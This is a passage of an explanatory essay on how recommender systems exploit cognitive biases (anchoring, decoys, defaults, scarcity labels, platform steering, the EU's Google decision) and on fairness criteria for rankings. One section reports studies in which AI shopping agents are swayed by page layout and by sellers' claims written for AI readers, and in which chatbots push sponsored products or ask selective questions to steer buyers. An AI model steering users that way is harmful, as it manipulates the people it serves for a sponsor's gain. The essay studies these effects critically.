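Some services show people a prediction of how many stars they would give an item. The number can act as an anchor, pulling their own ratings toward it. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested this in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011). They had 206 people watch the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rate it from 1 to 5. Most of them saw a randomly assigned rating, presented as a recommender's prediction for them.

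People who saw a predicted rating of 4.5 stars before the episode rated it 3.48 on average, those who saw 1.5 rated it 2.78, and those who saw no prediction rated it 3.22. The 0.7-star gap between the first two groups equals 0.71 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect. The gap was about as large when people saw the prediction after the episode, so the prediction probably changed how they rated the show rather than how much they enjoyed it.

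Trust in the system also seemed to matter. When the researchers described the recommender as being in early development, the gap fell to 0.25 stars and was not statistically significant. But each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

In another experiment, 61 people rated jokes while seeing a real system's predictions, which the researchers had raised or lowered by up to 1.5 stars. Ratings moved by an average of 0.35 stars for every star of distortion. This influence can make a recommender seem more accurate than it is, and it also corrupts the system's data. Suppose someone would give a joke 3 stars, but the system wrongly predicts 4. After seeing the prediction, the person gives it 3.35. The system's error then appears to be 0.65 stars instead of 1, and the system trains on the inflated rating.

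Inflated ratings can also cost users money. In related experiments, described on the Carlson School's page about Shawn Curley, one of the researchers, people named their own price for songs. They were willing to pay 10% to 15% more for each extra star in the displayed recommendation.

### Decoys

A decoy is an inferior option that makes one of the others look better. Suppose a flight site recommends the cheapest and the fastest flights to a city, then adds a third:

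| | Price | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | $300 | 14 hours |
| Fastest | $500 | 8 hours |
| Decoy | $520 | 9 hours |

With only the first two flights, a traveler has to decide whether saving six hours is worth $200. The decoy costs more and takes longer than the fastest flight, but it is not clearly worse than the cheapest flight, which takes five hours longer than the decoy. Adding the decoy gives the traveler an easy reason to choose the fastest flight, because it is better than the decoy on both price and time. The tradeoff between the first two flights has not changed, but a traveler who switches to the fastest flight because of the decoy spends $200 more.

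Many laboratory experiments have found the attraction effect, but usually with hypothetical choices between two or three options that differ in only two numbers. *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options* (Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues, 2022) tested it on a real flight comparison site. Some visitors saw the cheapest and fastest flights highlighted at the top of the page, while others also saw a decoy there. The main analysis covered 146,851 searches.

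The decoy had no detectable effect. About 17% of users selected a flight in each version. When the researchers could have used a decoy for either highlighted flight and chose which flight to promote at random, about 2% of users selected that flight and about 2% selected the other.

The team then split the searches in six ways, such as by price and by the number of flights available. Of the 12 resulting groups, only people searching more than 28 days before departure chose the promoted flight significantly more often (2.26% versus 1.72%). One such result in 12 could easily be chance, especially since people searching closer to departure tended to choose it less often.

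This is strong evidence about highlighting decoys in a real list, but weaker evidence about decoys in general. Searches returned 38 flights on average, so visitors had many other options, and those who saw no highlighted decoy could still find the same flight further down. The decoys also had to be real flights at real prices, whereas a shop that sets its own prices could design a more effective decoy.

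Personalization may reverse the decoy effect. *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems* reports a laboratory experiment in which a decoy increased demand for the promoted item when recommendations were general but reduced it when they were personalized. The paper's explanation is that an obviously poor suggestion makes people doubt a system that is supposed to know their tastes.

In *Decoy Effect in Search Interaction*, Chen and Sakai (2023) searched the logs of two laboratory studies of web search for accidental decoys, which are similar but worse results that happen to appear near a better one. Results with a decoy nearby had 44% higher odds of a click in one dataset and 24% higher odds in the other. However, a result counted as having a decoy only if independent raters had scored it at least two grades above the decoy. The least relevant results could therefore appear only in the comparison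 group, so the extra clicks may be due to the results' higher relevance rather than the decoys.

### First place, defaults and labels

The effect of position is better established. In the film experiment described earlier, participants favored their own group more when that group's recommendations appeared higher in the list. The end of a list can also attract attention. *The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem* (Schedl, Lesota and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which people voted more often for science stories at the beginning and end of a list, though the advantage of coming first was much larger.

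Choosing the first item can be rational. If a site usually puts the best match at the top, a busy person can save time by trusting the order. A platform that gives the top place to whoever pays most exploits that trust as well as people's limited attention.

A default is what happens if a person does nothing, such as the next video starting automatically or travel insurance staying in the basket. Suppose 1,000 people buy flights on a site and 100 of them want insurance. If the site adds insurance to every order and 30% of the other 900 don't notice, it sells 370 policies instead of 100. A recommender trained on these sales would also greatly overestimate demand for insurance.

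The size of such effects on real recommendation pages is uncertain. Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, cataloged 87 ways of influencing choices, including defaults, and found that researchers had studied only a small share of them in recommenders.

Labels such as "Only 2 left" suggest scarcity, while "50,000 sold" provides social proof, or evidence of what other people chose. Schedl and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to click on an item when they see that many others have clicked on it. This effect can reinforce itself, like the conformity bias in ratings.

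An accurate "only two left" label is useful to someone who needs three chairs. A shop exploits shoppers with the same label if it has hundreds of the chairs in its warehouse, or if it counts only one color to rush someone who would happily take another.

### When does influence become exploitation?

A site has to present its options somehow, so influence alone can't be the test of exploitation. Jesse and Jannach point out that no presentation is entirely neutral, since every list puts something first. In *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (2026), the legal scholar Jens-Uwe Franck and the economist Martin Peitz argue that an unordered list of everything available is generally not a useful standard of comparison, because selecting and ordering items is part of the service.

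Influence seems exploitative when it depends on a mistake the user would want to correct and the platform gains from that mistake at the user's expense. By this standard, putting the best-matching flight first is acceptable, but adding a decoy to sell a more expensive flight is exploitative, as is showing a countdown that restarts whenever the user reloads the page.

A system can exploit a bias without anyone having chosen to, as when one trained on clicks learns to show more alarming headlines. TikTok's recommender may be such a case. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission takes the preliminary view that the recommender's "rabbit hole effect" breaches the Digital Services Act, an EU law on the duties of online platforms.

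In other cases, a designer exploits the bias on purpose. Jesse and Jannach give the example of airline websites that do this to sell inessential extras. The designer's intent makes the company more blameworthy, but the customer loses the same amount either way. The difference in blame shrinks if a company learns from its own experiments that an automated system is exploiting users and leaves it running.

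The same techniques can also help people. Behavioral economists originally used "nudge" to mean something that guides people toward better decisions while leaving them free to choose otherwise. For example, a recipe site might recommend the rich dishes a user likes but highlight a healthier one among them. Rafai and colleagues note that economists preferred the word "sludge" for similar techniques that raise a seller's profit at the customer's expense. Information systems researchers often call both "digital nudges", which hides the most important difference between them, whether they help or harm the customer.

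A designer with good motives may still be wrong about what is better for the user. The healthier recipe might not suit someone recovering from an illness who needs to gain weight. It can also be hard to tell a nudge from sludge by looking at the page. Jesse and Jannach give the example of labels such as "Amazon's Choice", where it isn't always clear that the highlighted product is the best one for the customer.

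### Who is most susceptible?

A page that looks the same to everyone can still be unfair if its design misleads some groups more than others. Suppose a default leads 5% of graduates and 15% of people who left school early to buy a $40 extra they don't want. The average loss is $2 per graduate and $6 per early school leaver, and the second group probably has less money to begin with.

Rafai and colleagues cite laboratory research that found decoys had a stronger effect on people with lower literacy or cognitive ability, people who trust their intuition more, and younger people. This supports the concern about less educated users, though literacy and cognitive ability are not the same as education. It does not support the common assumption that older people are easier to manipulate, at least with decoys.

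The flight experiment could not test any of this, because the researchers analyzed features of each search, such as the device, but not the traveler's age or education. There could still be an effect on a small group even if the average effect is close to zero.

Adomavicius and colleagues checked whether characteristics such as sex, age and occupation made a difference to anchoring in their two television experiments. None had a significant effect, but each experiment had about 200 people spread over several groups, so only a large effect was likely to be detected.

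None of these experiments compared children with adults, so the finding that decoys work better on younger people doesn't show how decoys affect ten-year-olds. It is still reasonable to worry about children, because they have less experience of advertising and may not realize that a countdown is meant to rush them.

Personalization could widen any gap in how strongly these designs affect different people. Rafai and colleagues suggest that future research could identify who responds to decoys and lead to personalized nudges. A system trained on sales could target these people without knowing anyone's age or education. If "Only 2 left" makes some customers buy and others leave, the system will learn to show it to those who buy, so people who are easily rushed would see the most labels of this kind.

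### Steering and recommendation power

Steering users toward what serves the platform can exploit position bias even if everything on the page is true. Franck and Peitz use a simple scoring rule that shows how:

*score = estimated value of the offer to the user − α × price*

The number α determines how much the price counts. Suppose a guest would value a night at hotel A at $200 and a night at hotel B at $180:

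| | Value to guest | Price | Guest's net benefit | Score if α = 0 | Score if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel A | $200 | $150 | $50 | 200 | 50 |
| Hotel B | $180 | $100 | $80 | 180 | 80 |

When α is 1, the site ranks hotels by the guest's net benefit and puts B first. When α is below 0.4, it puts A first. A guest who trusts the order and books A is $30 worse off than with B. If the site charges the hotel a 15% commission, it earns $22.50 from A and $15 from B, so it has a reason to keep α low.

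A low α doesn't prove that a platform has bad motives. Franck and Peitz show that if all sellers have the same costs, a platform that gives equal weight to buyers' benefit and sellers' profit will set α to 0, because a higher price moves money from the buyer to the seller without changing the total. If the platform gave more weight to sellers' profit than to buyers' benefit, a higher price would improve an offer's rank.

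Sellers also respond to the ranking rule. If price has little effect on rank, hotels have less reason to keep their prices down, which a comparison of two rankings at today's prices would miss. Franck and Peitz warn that accounting for changes in prices and other seller decisions can even reverse the conclusion about whether a ranking helps or harms welfare.

*Recommendation Power*, a companion paper by Franck and Peitz (2026), explains why some platforms have so much scope to steer users. Information power is control over what users notice, compare and choose. Intermediation power arises when businesses depend on a platform to reach customers. A platform has recommendation power when it has both. A magazine that reviews hotels may influence its readers, but hotels can usually fill their rooms without it. A booking site that most travelers use can influence guests and control hotels' access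 to them.

The paper compares platforms' behavior with independent advice and lists 15 other objectives that may lead platforms to depart from such advice. These include earning commissions, selling their own products, charging for prominence and learning more about users' preferences. This is difficult for regulators because different objectives can produce the same list. A hotel may come first because it suits the guest or because it pays the platform more, and neither the guest nor a rival hotel can usually tell which.

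Franck and Peitz distinguish two kinds of possible harm from biased rankings. Exploitation means extracting more money from users or businesses, for example by steering guests to hotels that pay a higher commission. Foreclosure means weakening competitors, for example by hiding hotels that offer lower prices on their own websites. Foreclosure can also hurt users who never see the biased ranking, because they later have fewer competing services to choose from.

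### The Google Search decision

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) bans self-preferencing, a form of steering in which a platform ranks its own services more favorably than similar services from other companies. The ban applies to gatekeepers, the large platforms that the European Commission has designated under the law. It covers visibility as well as position, so a gatekeeper can break it without putting its own service first.

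On July 23, 2026, the European Commission fined Google €460 million for self-preferencing in its search results. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google gave its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominence than those of similar services, such as by placing them at the top of the page and using enhanced visuals. PPC Land reports in *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* that the 153-page decision covers nine services, including a solitaire game.

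Abi Hanna (2026), in *Premières sanctions pour Google au titre du DMA*, breaks the Commission's reasoning into three steps. The Commission identified Google's services that are separate from its search engine, found similar services run by other companies, and compared how prominently Google displayed the two groups. For example, rival map services could appear in the results, but only Google Maps had special features such as a button for directions, which a person in a hurry would naturally use.

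The Commission had already punished Google for similar conduct in 2017, for favoring its own shopping service. As Abi Hanna explains, that case relied on the general ban on abusing a dominant position, so the Commission had to show that Google was dominant and that its conduct could harm competition. The DMA requires neither, which makes enforcement easier but also means the new decision is not evidence of how many users made worse choices or how much they lost.

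The Commission let Google choose between giving rivals the same visibility and no longer highlighting its own services. Giving rivals directions buttons would help people who prefer another map, while removing Google's button would treat the companies equally but make the page less convenient. By the time of the decision, Google had started testing changes, which the Commission was still assessing.

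The self-preferencing ban also does not cover many kinds of steering. It applies only to gatekeepers and mainly covers how they treat their own services. A smaller booking site that favors independent hotels paying higher commissions is not covered, although its guests lose just as much. Franck and Peitz note that the DMA does not regulate recommendation power as such, though some of its other duties on ranking, data and transparency limit how gatekeepers can use that power.

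### When an AI assistant does the shopping

Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that the way a shop presents its products also sways AI assistants. An assistant may therefore not fully protect people from these tricks, even though it can read every product description and fatigue or fear of missing a sale don't affect it.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) showed AI agents, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, screenshots of a mock online shop and asked them to put one product in the basket. When told to ignore position and prioritize price, the agents gave price much more weight, but position still had an economically meaningful effect on their choices. A shop could therefore influence what agents buy for customers by rearranging the page, even if the customers never see it.

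Newer models may be less sensitive to position but still be influenced by sales labels. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) measured how often models recommended the right product before and after the researchers added a source of bias. In one set of shopping tests, a change involving position barely affected Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, which was 92% before and 94% after. Labels such as "Sold 50k+ units" reduced every model's accuracy, by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points. The models' responses to marketing such as "Flash Sale ends soon" differed clearly.

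Sales figures can be informative, so an assistant should not always ignore them. But the fall in accuracy shows that the models gave them too much weight relative to the facts about the product. If millions of people use the same assistant, its bias could lead them all to make the same mistake.

Sellers can also write descriptions with AI readers in mind. In its skincare tests, *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) used appeals to authority at three levels of strength, from "Formulated with dermatologist input" to a claim that mentioned a university laboratory, a journal article and an award. An assistant that accepts such claims without checking them would reward the sellers most willing to exaggerate.

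These tests don't show exactly what customers experience. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, notes that most earlier research sent researcher-written requests directly to the models instead of using consumer apps. An app may add instructions, search results or safeguards. The models in the 2025 test are also no longer current.

The company running the assistant may have its own reasons to steer people. In two experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 participants chose an eBook from a real catalog using either a chatbot or an ordinary search page. The researchers chose at random which books were sponsored. According to a summary of the results in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), people chose sponsored books substantially more often when the chatbot actively promoted them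 than when the books only appeared prominently in traditional search results.

The experiments found no evidence that people ended up with books they valued less. Participants could keep their book or exchange it for $1, and the groups did not differ significantly in this choice. But the offer is a crude measure of harm, because someone persuaded to take a book they value at $3 over one they value at $8 would still refuse the dollar.

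A chatbot can also steer people through the questions it asks. If a laptop maker pays for promotion and its laptops have excellent screens but short battery life, the chatbot might ask about screen quality but not battery life. It could then recommend the sponsored laptop as the best match for what the customer said. *Selective Elicitation* tested this kind of influence, but with simulated shoppers whose preferences the researchers had specified, so the size of the effect on real people is unknown.

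## What would make a recommender fair?

To correct unfair recommendations, a platform first needs a fairness criterion, a rule for deciding which differences between people are acceptable. Researchers have proposed many criteria, and in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) doubt that any single definition will suit every use.

Most fairness criteria compare how people are treated relative to one another. A booking site that steered every guest to an overpriced hotel could meet these criteria, because it would treat all its guests equally badly. The criteria are therefore more useful against unequal recommendations and unequal access than against the exploitation of cognitive biases.

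### Equal quality and a guaranteed minimum

A common criterion for users is equal recommendation quality across groups. Researchers score each person's list, for example by NDCG, and compare the group averages:

*quality gap = | average quality for group A − average quality for group B |*

This would expose a model that serves older listeners badly while raising the overall average. It misses differences within each group, and a platform can satisfy it by leveling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off while nobody gains. Suppose a music service can choose among three systems:

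| | Quality for pop fans | Quality for choral fans | Gap | Lowest quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| System 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| System 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

System 2 has no gap, but it is worse than system 1 for pop fans and no better for choral fans. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) points out that strict equality generally requires this kind of loss whenever the best possible list would suit some people better than others.

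A guaranteed minimum avoids the problem because it depends only on the worst-served person or group, so it favors system 3. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, define it for individuals:

*a user's benefit = expected value of the user's recommendation ÷ value of the user's best match*

*guaranteed minimum = the lowest benefit of any user*

Without the division, one user who liked nothing in the catalog would keep the minimum near zero whatever the system did. But the division also hides poor service caused by gaps in the catalog. If the catalog contains no good choral music, the least bad choral record counts as a perfect recommendation.

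A minimum for individuals doesn't necessarily protect groups. In simulations reported in *Equity by Design* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026), disadvantaged groups still got recommendations 20% to 40% less relevant than advantaged groups, whether the system maximized the average or the individual minimum. The gaps shrank when the system minimized the average loss among the worst-off groups.

### Envy-freeness

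A recommender is envy-free if nobody would prefer someone else's recommendations to their own. For every pair of users, such as Ana and Ben, this must hold:

*value to Ana of Ben's recommendations ≤ value to Ana of her own recommendations + ε*

The small number ε allows for differences too slight to matter. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) defines a related measure, the degree of envy, which is how much more Ana would value Ben's list than hers, or zero if she prefers her own. Averaging this over all pairs of users gives a score for the whole system.

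Envy-freeness allows people with different tastes to get different recommendations, as long as no one would prefer another person's recommendations to their own. To check whether Ana envies Ben, we only need to know whether she would prefer his list to hers, not whether the two of them are equally satisfied.

However, a site that recommends the same ten blockbusters to everyone is envy-free, because no user could prefer another's list. The criterion is also hard to test, because logs don't record what one user would have thought of another's recommendations. Do and colleagues propose an audit in which the platform sometimes shows a user the recommendations it would have given someone else, while limiting how much worse the user's experience can become. To keep the audit manageable on a large service, they would accept a guarantee that most users prefer their own recommendations to those of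 nearly all other users.

Only the platform can run such an audit, and it would have to make sure that other people's recommendations don't reveal private information. An audit that measured value by clicks could also miss the unfairness that matters most. A woman who has rarely seen vacancies for mechanics might ignore them when they appeared, and the platform would conclude that she didn't envy the men who are usually shown them.

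### Calibration

A list of recommendations is calibrated if it keeps the proportions of the user's interests. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) traces the term to a 2018 paper by Steck. In Steck's example, a person has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, so about 70% of their recommendations should be romances and 30% action films.

An accurate recommender may not do this. If all it knows is that the person picks a romance 70% of the time, it will score the most hits by recommending nothing but romances. A standard measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

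*mismatch = the sum, over all genres, of p × ln(p ÷ q)*

Here, *p* is the genre's share of the user's history and *q* is its share of the list. A list of nine romances and one action film scores 0.15, a list of eight and two scores 0.03, and a list of seven and three scores 0. A list with no action films would make the formula divide by zero, so the formula needs a small adjustment.

Calibration protects a person's lesser interests, and researchers also use it to match the popularity of recommended items to that of the user's past choices. But it usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and it assumes that past choices show what a person wants now. Someone who watched cartoons with their children for years may not want them after the children leave home. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach note that calibration can even reduce variety for a person whose history contains only one kind of film.

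### Counterfactual fairness

A recommender is counterfactually fair if a person would get the same recommendations had their sex, race or other protected attribute been different. *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation* (2021) defines this in terms of probabilities, since a system may not produce the same list every time:

*chance of each possible list for this user = chance of the same list if only the protected attribute changed*

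The paper illustrates the idea with college admissions. A student's result should be the same if their sex were different but their grades and recommendation letters were unchanged. This standard is often more reasonable than requiring equal admission rates, because men and women may prefer different majors.

The earlier tests that changed "woman" to "man" in a request to a language model were rough checks of this kind, but they could detect only the direct effect of that word. Suppose garages refused to hire a woman because of her sex, and a job site then recommends office work because she has never worked in a garage. Changing her stated sex would not change the list, yet her sex still affected it through her work history. A stricter test would hold constant only the features that don't depend on sex. Someone has to decide which features those are, because the data alone are rarely enough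 to identify them.

*A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) reports the objection that removing protected attributes inevitably makes recommendations worse, because they can legitimately influence what people like, as race may influence cultural preferences. The objection is stronger for novels than for jobs, where an applicant's skills and stated wishes should matter far more than their race. Counterfactual fairness also does not require recommendations to be good, so a system that gives everyone random recommendations satisfies it.

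### Equal access to options

Equal access means that each group's eligible members have the same chance of seeing an option where they are likely to notice it:

*share of eligible women who see the job = share of eligible men who see it*

Suppose a city has 300 qualified male mechanics and 100 qualified female ones. If a job ad reaches 150 of the men and 50 of the women, its audience is 75% male, but the men and women each had a 50% chance of seeing it. If it reaches 100 of each, the audience is balanced, but all of the women see the ad and only a third of the men do. The gender split of the audience is therefore not enough to tell whether the ad was shown fairly.

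Deciding who is eligible is difficult. Counting only qualified mechanics ignores people who could train for the job, and perhaps would have if employers had been more welcoming. Counting every adult means showing the ad to many people who can't do the job or don't want it. Meta's measure for correcting its ad delivery, which a later section examines, compares an ad's viewers with the audience the advertiser targeted.

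Equal access to one job is also not enough if the site still shows its better-paid vacancies mostly to men. The criterion sets no minimum either, so an ad that reaches 1% of each group passes.

### Exposure in proportion to merit

Fairness to providers matters to users because it affects which songs, sellers or job applicants they can find. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, argue that the attention an item receives should be proportional to its relevance:

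*attention to item 1 ÷ relevance of item 1 = attention to item 2 ÷ relevance of item 2*

A single ranking can rarely achieve this. Two songs may be almost equally relevant, but only one can be first, and the first position gets much more attention. Biega and colleagues therefore add up attention and relevance over many rankings, so that an item placed too low in one ranking can be placed higher in a later one.

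Suppose a music service ranks four songs, two by artists in group A and two by artists in group B. The exposure at position *r* is 1/log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *r*), the same discount that NDCG uses.

| Position | Exposure | Order 1: by relevance | Order 2: B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | A, 0.82 | B, 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.63 | A, 0.81 | B, 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.50 | B, 0.80 | A, 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.43 | B, 0.79 | A, 0.81 |

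If the service always ranks by relevance, group A gets 1.63 units of exposure and group B gets 0.93. That is 1.75 times as much exposure for group A, although its songs are only about 2.5% more relevant on average. If the service alternates between the two orders, each group averages 1.28. The sum of each song's relevance times its exposure is 2.071 for the relevance order and averages 2.064 for the alternation, so equal exposure reduces the relevance listeners get by only about 0.3%. To make exposure exactly proportional to the groups' relevance, the service would use the relevance order about 52% of the time.

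The alternation is fair to the groups but not to every artist. Group B's better song, with a relevance of 0.80, averages 0.75 units of exposure, while group A's weaker song, with a relevance of 0.81, gets only 0.53. Rotating all four songs equally through every position would fix this and still reduce ranking quality by only about 0.4%. Biega and colleagues point out that giving each individual exposure in proportion to relevance also gives groups their proportional share, but fairness between groups doesn't guarantee fairness to individuals.

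### What counts as merit?

In a similar example by Singh and Joachims, employers see three male applicants with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, followed by three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. With the weights above, the women get about 45% less exposure than the men. Relevance is the share of employers who consider an applicant suitable, and Singh and Joachims acknowledge in a footnote that the men's small advantage could come from 3% of employers being biased against women. In that case, giving exposure in proportion to relevance would reduce the effect of the bias but still treat it as a difference in merit.

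This is a general weakness of the criterion. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) observes that researchers allocate exposure by "worthiness" without defining it, and often use relevance in its place. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) says that what counts as merit depends on a person's worldview and idea of equal opportunity. For example, people may disagree about whether an applicant who took five years off to care for a parent should rank lower than one with unbroken experience.

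Biega and colleagues suggest giving everyone equal attention when a platform suspects that its relevance scores are biased and can't correct them confidently. They recommend the same for lists where nobody should have an advantage, such as the candidates on an election website.

Even if everyone agrees on the relevance scores, someone has to choose how steeply exposure should rise with them. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) allows merit to equal relevance, its square or its square root. An item half as relevant as another would deserve 50%, 25% or 71% as much exposure, respectively. The paper also relaxes strict proportionality when one item is highly relevant and the rest are nearly irrelevant. The lower items will get some attention anyway, so the rule lets less relevant items exceed their share of exposure and only prevents more relevant items from doing so.

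Averaging over many rankings can also hide unfairness, because the queries may not be equally valuable. A carpenter who comes first in searches for small repairs but last in searches for new kitchens could get a fair amount of attention in total and still earn much less than an equally good competitor. In *What's in a Query*, Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025) study whether attention is proportional to relevance across different search queries.

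Exposure to some people is also worth more than exposure to others. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) proves that a ranking can satisfy the exposure criterion even when some providers would much prefer the places given to others. Suppose Ana has a 90% chance of playing a song by artist X and an 80% chance of playing one by artist Y, while Ben's chances are 50% and 60%. The two artists have the same total relevance, so each deserves one of the two available slots. The best arrangement for the listeners shows X to Ana and Y to Ben. X can then expect 0.9 plays and Y only 0.6, despite their equal merit and exposure.

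### When two criteria conflict

A platform can't always satisfy criteria for users and providers together. Suppose Ana values jazz at 1 and folk at 0.5, while Ben values jazz at 1 and folk at 0. The service recommends one song at a time and considers three rules:

| Rule | Ana's share of jazz | Ana's benefit | Ben's share of jazz | Ben's benefit | Who would prefer the other's list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
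| Always play the favorite | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 | Nobody |
| Exposure in proportion to each listener's taste | 67% | 0.83 | 100% | 1 | Ana |
| Equal exposure for jazz and folk | 50% | 0.75 | 50% | 0.50 | Nobody |

Under the second rule, folk musicians get exposure from Ana because she likes folk a little, and none from Ben because he dislikes it. Ana's broader taste therefore leaves her worse off than she would be with Ben's recommendations. Do and colleagues proved that this kind of exposure rule is not always envy-free, whereas a rule that fixes the same shares for everyone is. But in this case, fixed shares make both listeners worse off than the rule they replace, so removing envy doesn't always help users.

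### What does fairness to providers cost users?

Greenwood and colleagues studied when a system can guarantee both users and items a good minimum benefit. They measured an item's benefit as the value it gets from its recommendations, divided by the value it would get if the system recommended it to everyone.

If half of the users love film X and the other half love film Y, the system can be fair to both films while giving everyone their favorite. But if everyone values X at 0.99 and Y at 0.01, every recommendation of Y disappoints someone. Guaranteeing Y 30% of the recommendations lowers every user's expected benefit by about 30%, and an even split lowers it by about half.

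The second case depends on a demanding idea of fairness, in which a film that hardly anyone likes is entitled to as large a share of the audience as a favorite. If exposure were proportional to relevance, Y would get only 1% of the recommendations, and users would be about 1% worse off.

Greenwood and colleagues proved a more general version for two types of user with opposite tastes. Users lose least from fairness to items when the two types are equally common, and lose more as one type becomes more common than the other. Greenwood's team then built a prototype recommender for arXiv, a site where scientists post papers. When it recommended each reader's best match, more than 47% of papers had almost no chance of reaching anyone. In line with the theory, readers lost more from fairness to papers when their group had similar interests.

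They also warn that a rule protecting items can harm users whose tastes the system knows little about. In the worst case, these users get whatever people in general like least, even if the system is trying to maximize the guaranteed minimum for users. The system estimates that they will lose little, but this estimate may be wrong. In the arXiv test, readers with little data got poor recommendations, but fairness to papers did not make this worse on average.

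These results cover one recommendation per user. In February 2026, Seputis and colleagues tested longer lists using film ratings from MovieLens, product reviews from Amazon and simulated data. They required every item to reach a minimum number of users, and tested minimums up to the highest possible. With one recommendation each, this barely reduced users' average benefit. With ten, the highest minimum reduced it by 15% to 25%. Their explanation is that the system has to fill the extra places with items people like less and less, so the losses add up, especially when many people want the same few items.

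Part of the result for single recommendations seems trivial. The MovieLens data cover 943 people and 1,680 films, so with one recommendation each, at least 737 films reach nobody. The highest possible minimum is therefore zero, and the requirement has no effect. It has an effect in the other two datasets, which have equal numbers of users and items. With ten recommendations per user, it forces every item there to reach exactly ten people, however many would have liked it. The loss of 15% to 25% comes from requiring nearly equal exposure regardless of merit, and a rule based on merit would probably cause a smaller loss.

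The study also assumes that people pay equal attention to every position in a list and treats the system's predictions as users' real tastes. Even so, it helps to explain why the four songs above could share exposure with a loss of only 0.3%. They were almost equally relevant, and all of them stayed on the page. The loss becomes large when making a list fairer replaces things people want with things they don't.

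### Faults in the measures

A platform that has chosen a fairness criterion still needs a way to measure how closely its recommendations meet it. Rampisela studied more than 29 fairness measures and found that many can be misleading, particularly those that measure fairness to items.

Some fairness measures can't reach the ends of their scales. If a measure supposedly runs from 0 (unfair) to 1 (fair), a score of 0.20 looks bad even when the best achievable score with those users and items is 0.22, which means the system is doing nearly as well as it can. A perfect score can be out of reach, for example, when there are more items than places to show them, so some items must go without exposure.

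An unfair recommender can just as easily look fair. Suppose two users each see the same three items, and a researcher scores the items' exposure with a version of the Gini index that gives more weight to higher positions. The most unequal arrangement puts the items in the same order for both users, yet it scores only 0.156 on a scale where 1 should mean complete inequality. The fairest arrangement scores 0.037. A reader who didn't know these limits would think even the worst arrangement was quite fair.

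Other measures give scores that barely differ between systems. Rampisela cites a case in which two measures, both running from 0 for fair to 1 for unfair, scored the same set of systems. One gave scores between 0 and 0.04, which makes the systems look almost perfectly fair, while the other gave scores between 0.6 and 1, which makes them look quite unfair.

Some fairness formulas fail in ordinary situations. One, based on entropy, measures how evenly exposure is spread, but if any item never appears, it requires the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Another counts the items that receive at least an equal share of the recommendations, rounded down. If there are fewer recommendation slots than items, that share rounds down to zero and every system gets a perfect score. This happened in the MovieLens test with one recommendation per user. A third counts only whether an item appears at all,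 so an item shown once counts as much as one shown a thousand times.

Rampisela corrected several measures by rescaling them to the worst and best scores achievable with the data:

*corrected score = (score − worst achievable) ÷ (best achievable − worst achievable)*

If the worst achievable score is 0, the 0.20 in the first example becomes 0.91. This doesn't work for every measure, because the achievable limits are sometimes unknown. Rampisela also found that some measures that combine fairness with relevance hardly respond to changes in either, and recommends measuring the two separately.

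Measures for users have faults too. Rampisela found only one existing measure of individual fairness that accounts for whether two users are similar, and it compares the items they receive instead of how well those items suit them. It would count giving two similar people different films as unfair, even if both were equally happy with what they got. Rampisela's alternative compares the quality of users' recommendation lists and gives more weight to pairs of similar users.

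These faults matter most when a company reports a single score as proof that its system is fair. Comparing two systems on the same data with the same measure is safer, although another measure may rank them differently.

### Are equal numbers the same as justice?

Critics argue that even a perfect measure would miss much of what people mean by fairness. *Multistakeholder Fairness in Tourism* (Müllner, Schreuer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 publications on tourism management and 20 from computer science. It found that computer scientists relied heavily on a few mathematical criteria and knew too little about the needs of the people affected. Tourism researchers more often tried to find out what those people needed, and involved them in decisions.

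A travel site, for example, could give every user equally good recommendations and every hotel its proportional share of exposure, and still send so many people to one town that residents can no longer afford the rent. None of the criteria above would measure this harm, because the residents are neither users nor providers.

Deldjoo and colleagues similarly criticise many papers on film recommendation for treating too few recommendations of niche films as unfair, without any sign that people outside computer science are debating the question. Job recommendations are different because there is a public debate about discrimination and some agreement about what is wrong. User studies cited by Rampisela suggest that some of what people want from a fair recommender is closer to privacy, inclusion and transparency than to the equality that most measures track.

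Fairness formulas are still useful because people often can't see unfair recommendations without numbers, which is why Global Witness had to count who saw its job ads on Facebook. A formula also commits a platform to a definition that outsiders can test and dispute, unlike a promise to "treat everyone fairly".

Consulting people doesn't remove the need to choose between their interests. The tourism research that Müllner and colleagues reviewed describes conservation groups, travel agencies, businesses and residents whose aims are hard to reconcile. If a town decides after a public meeting that visitors should spread out more, it still needs to measure whether they do.

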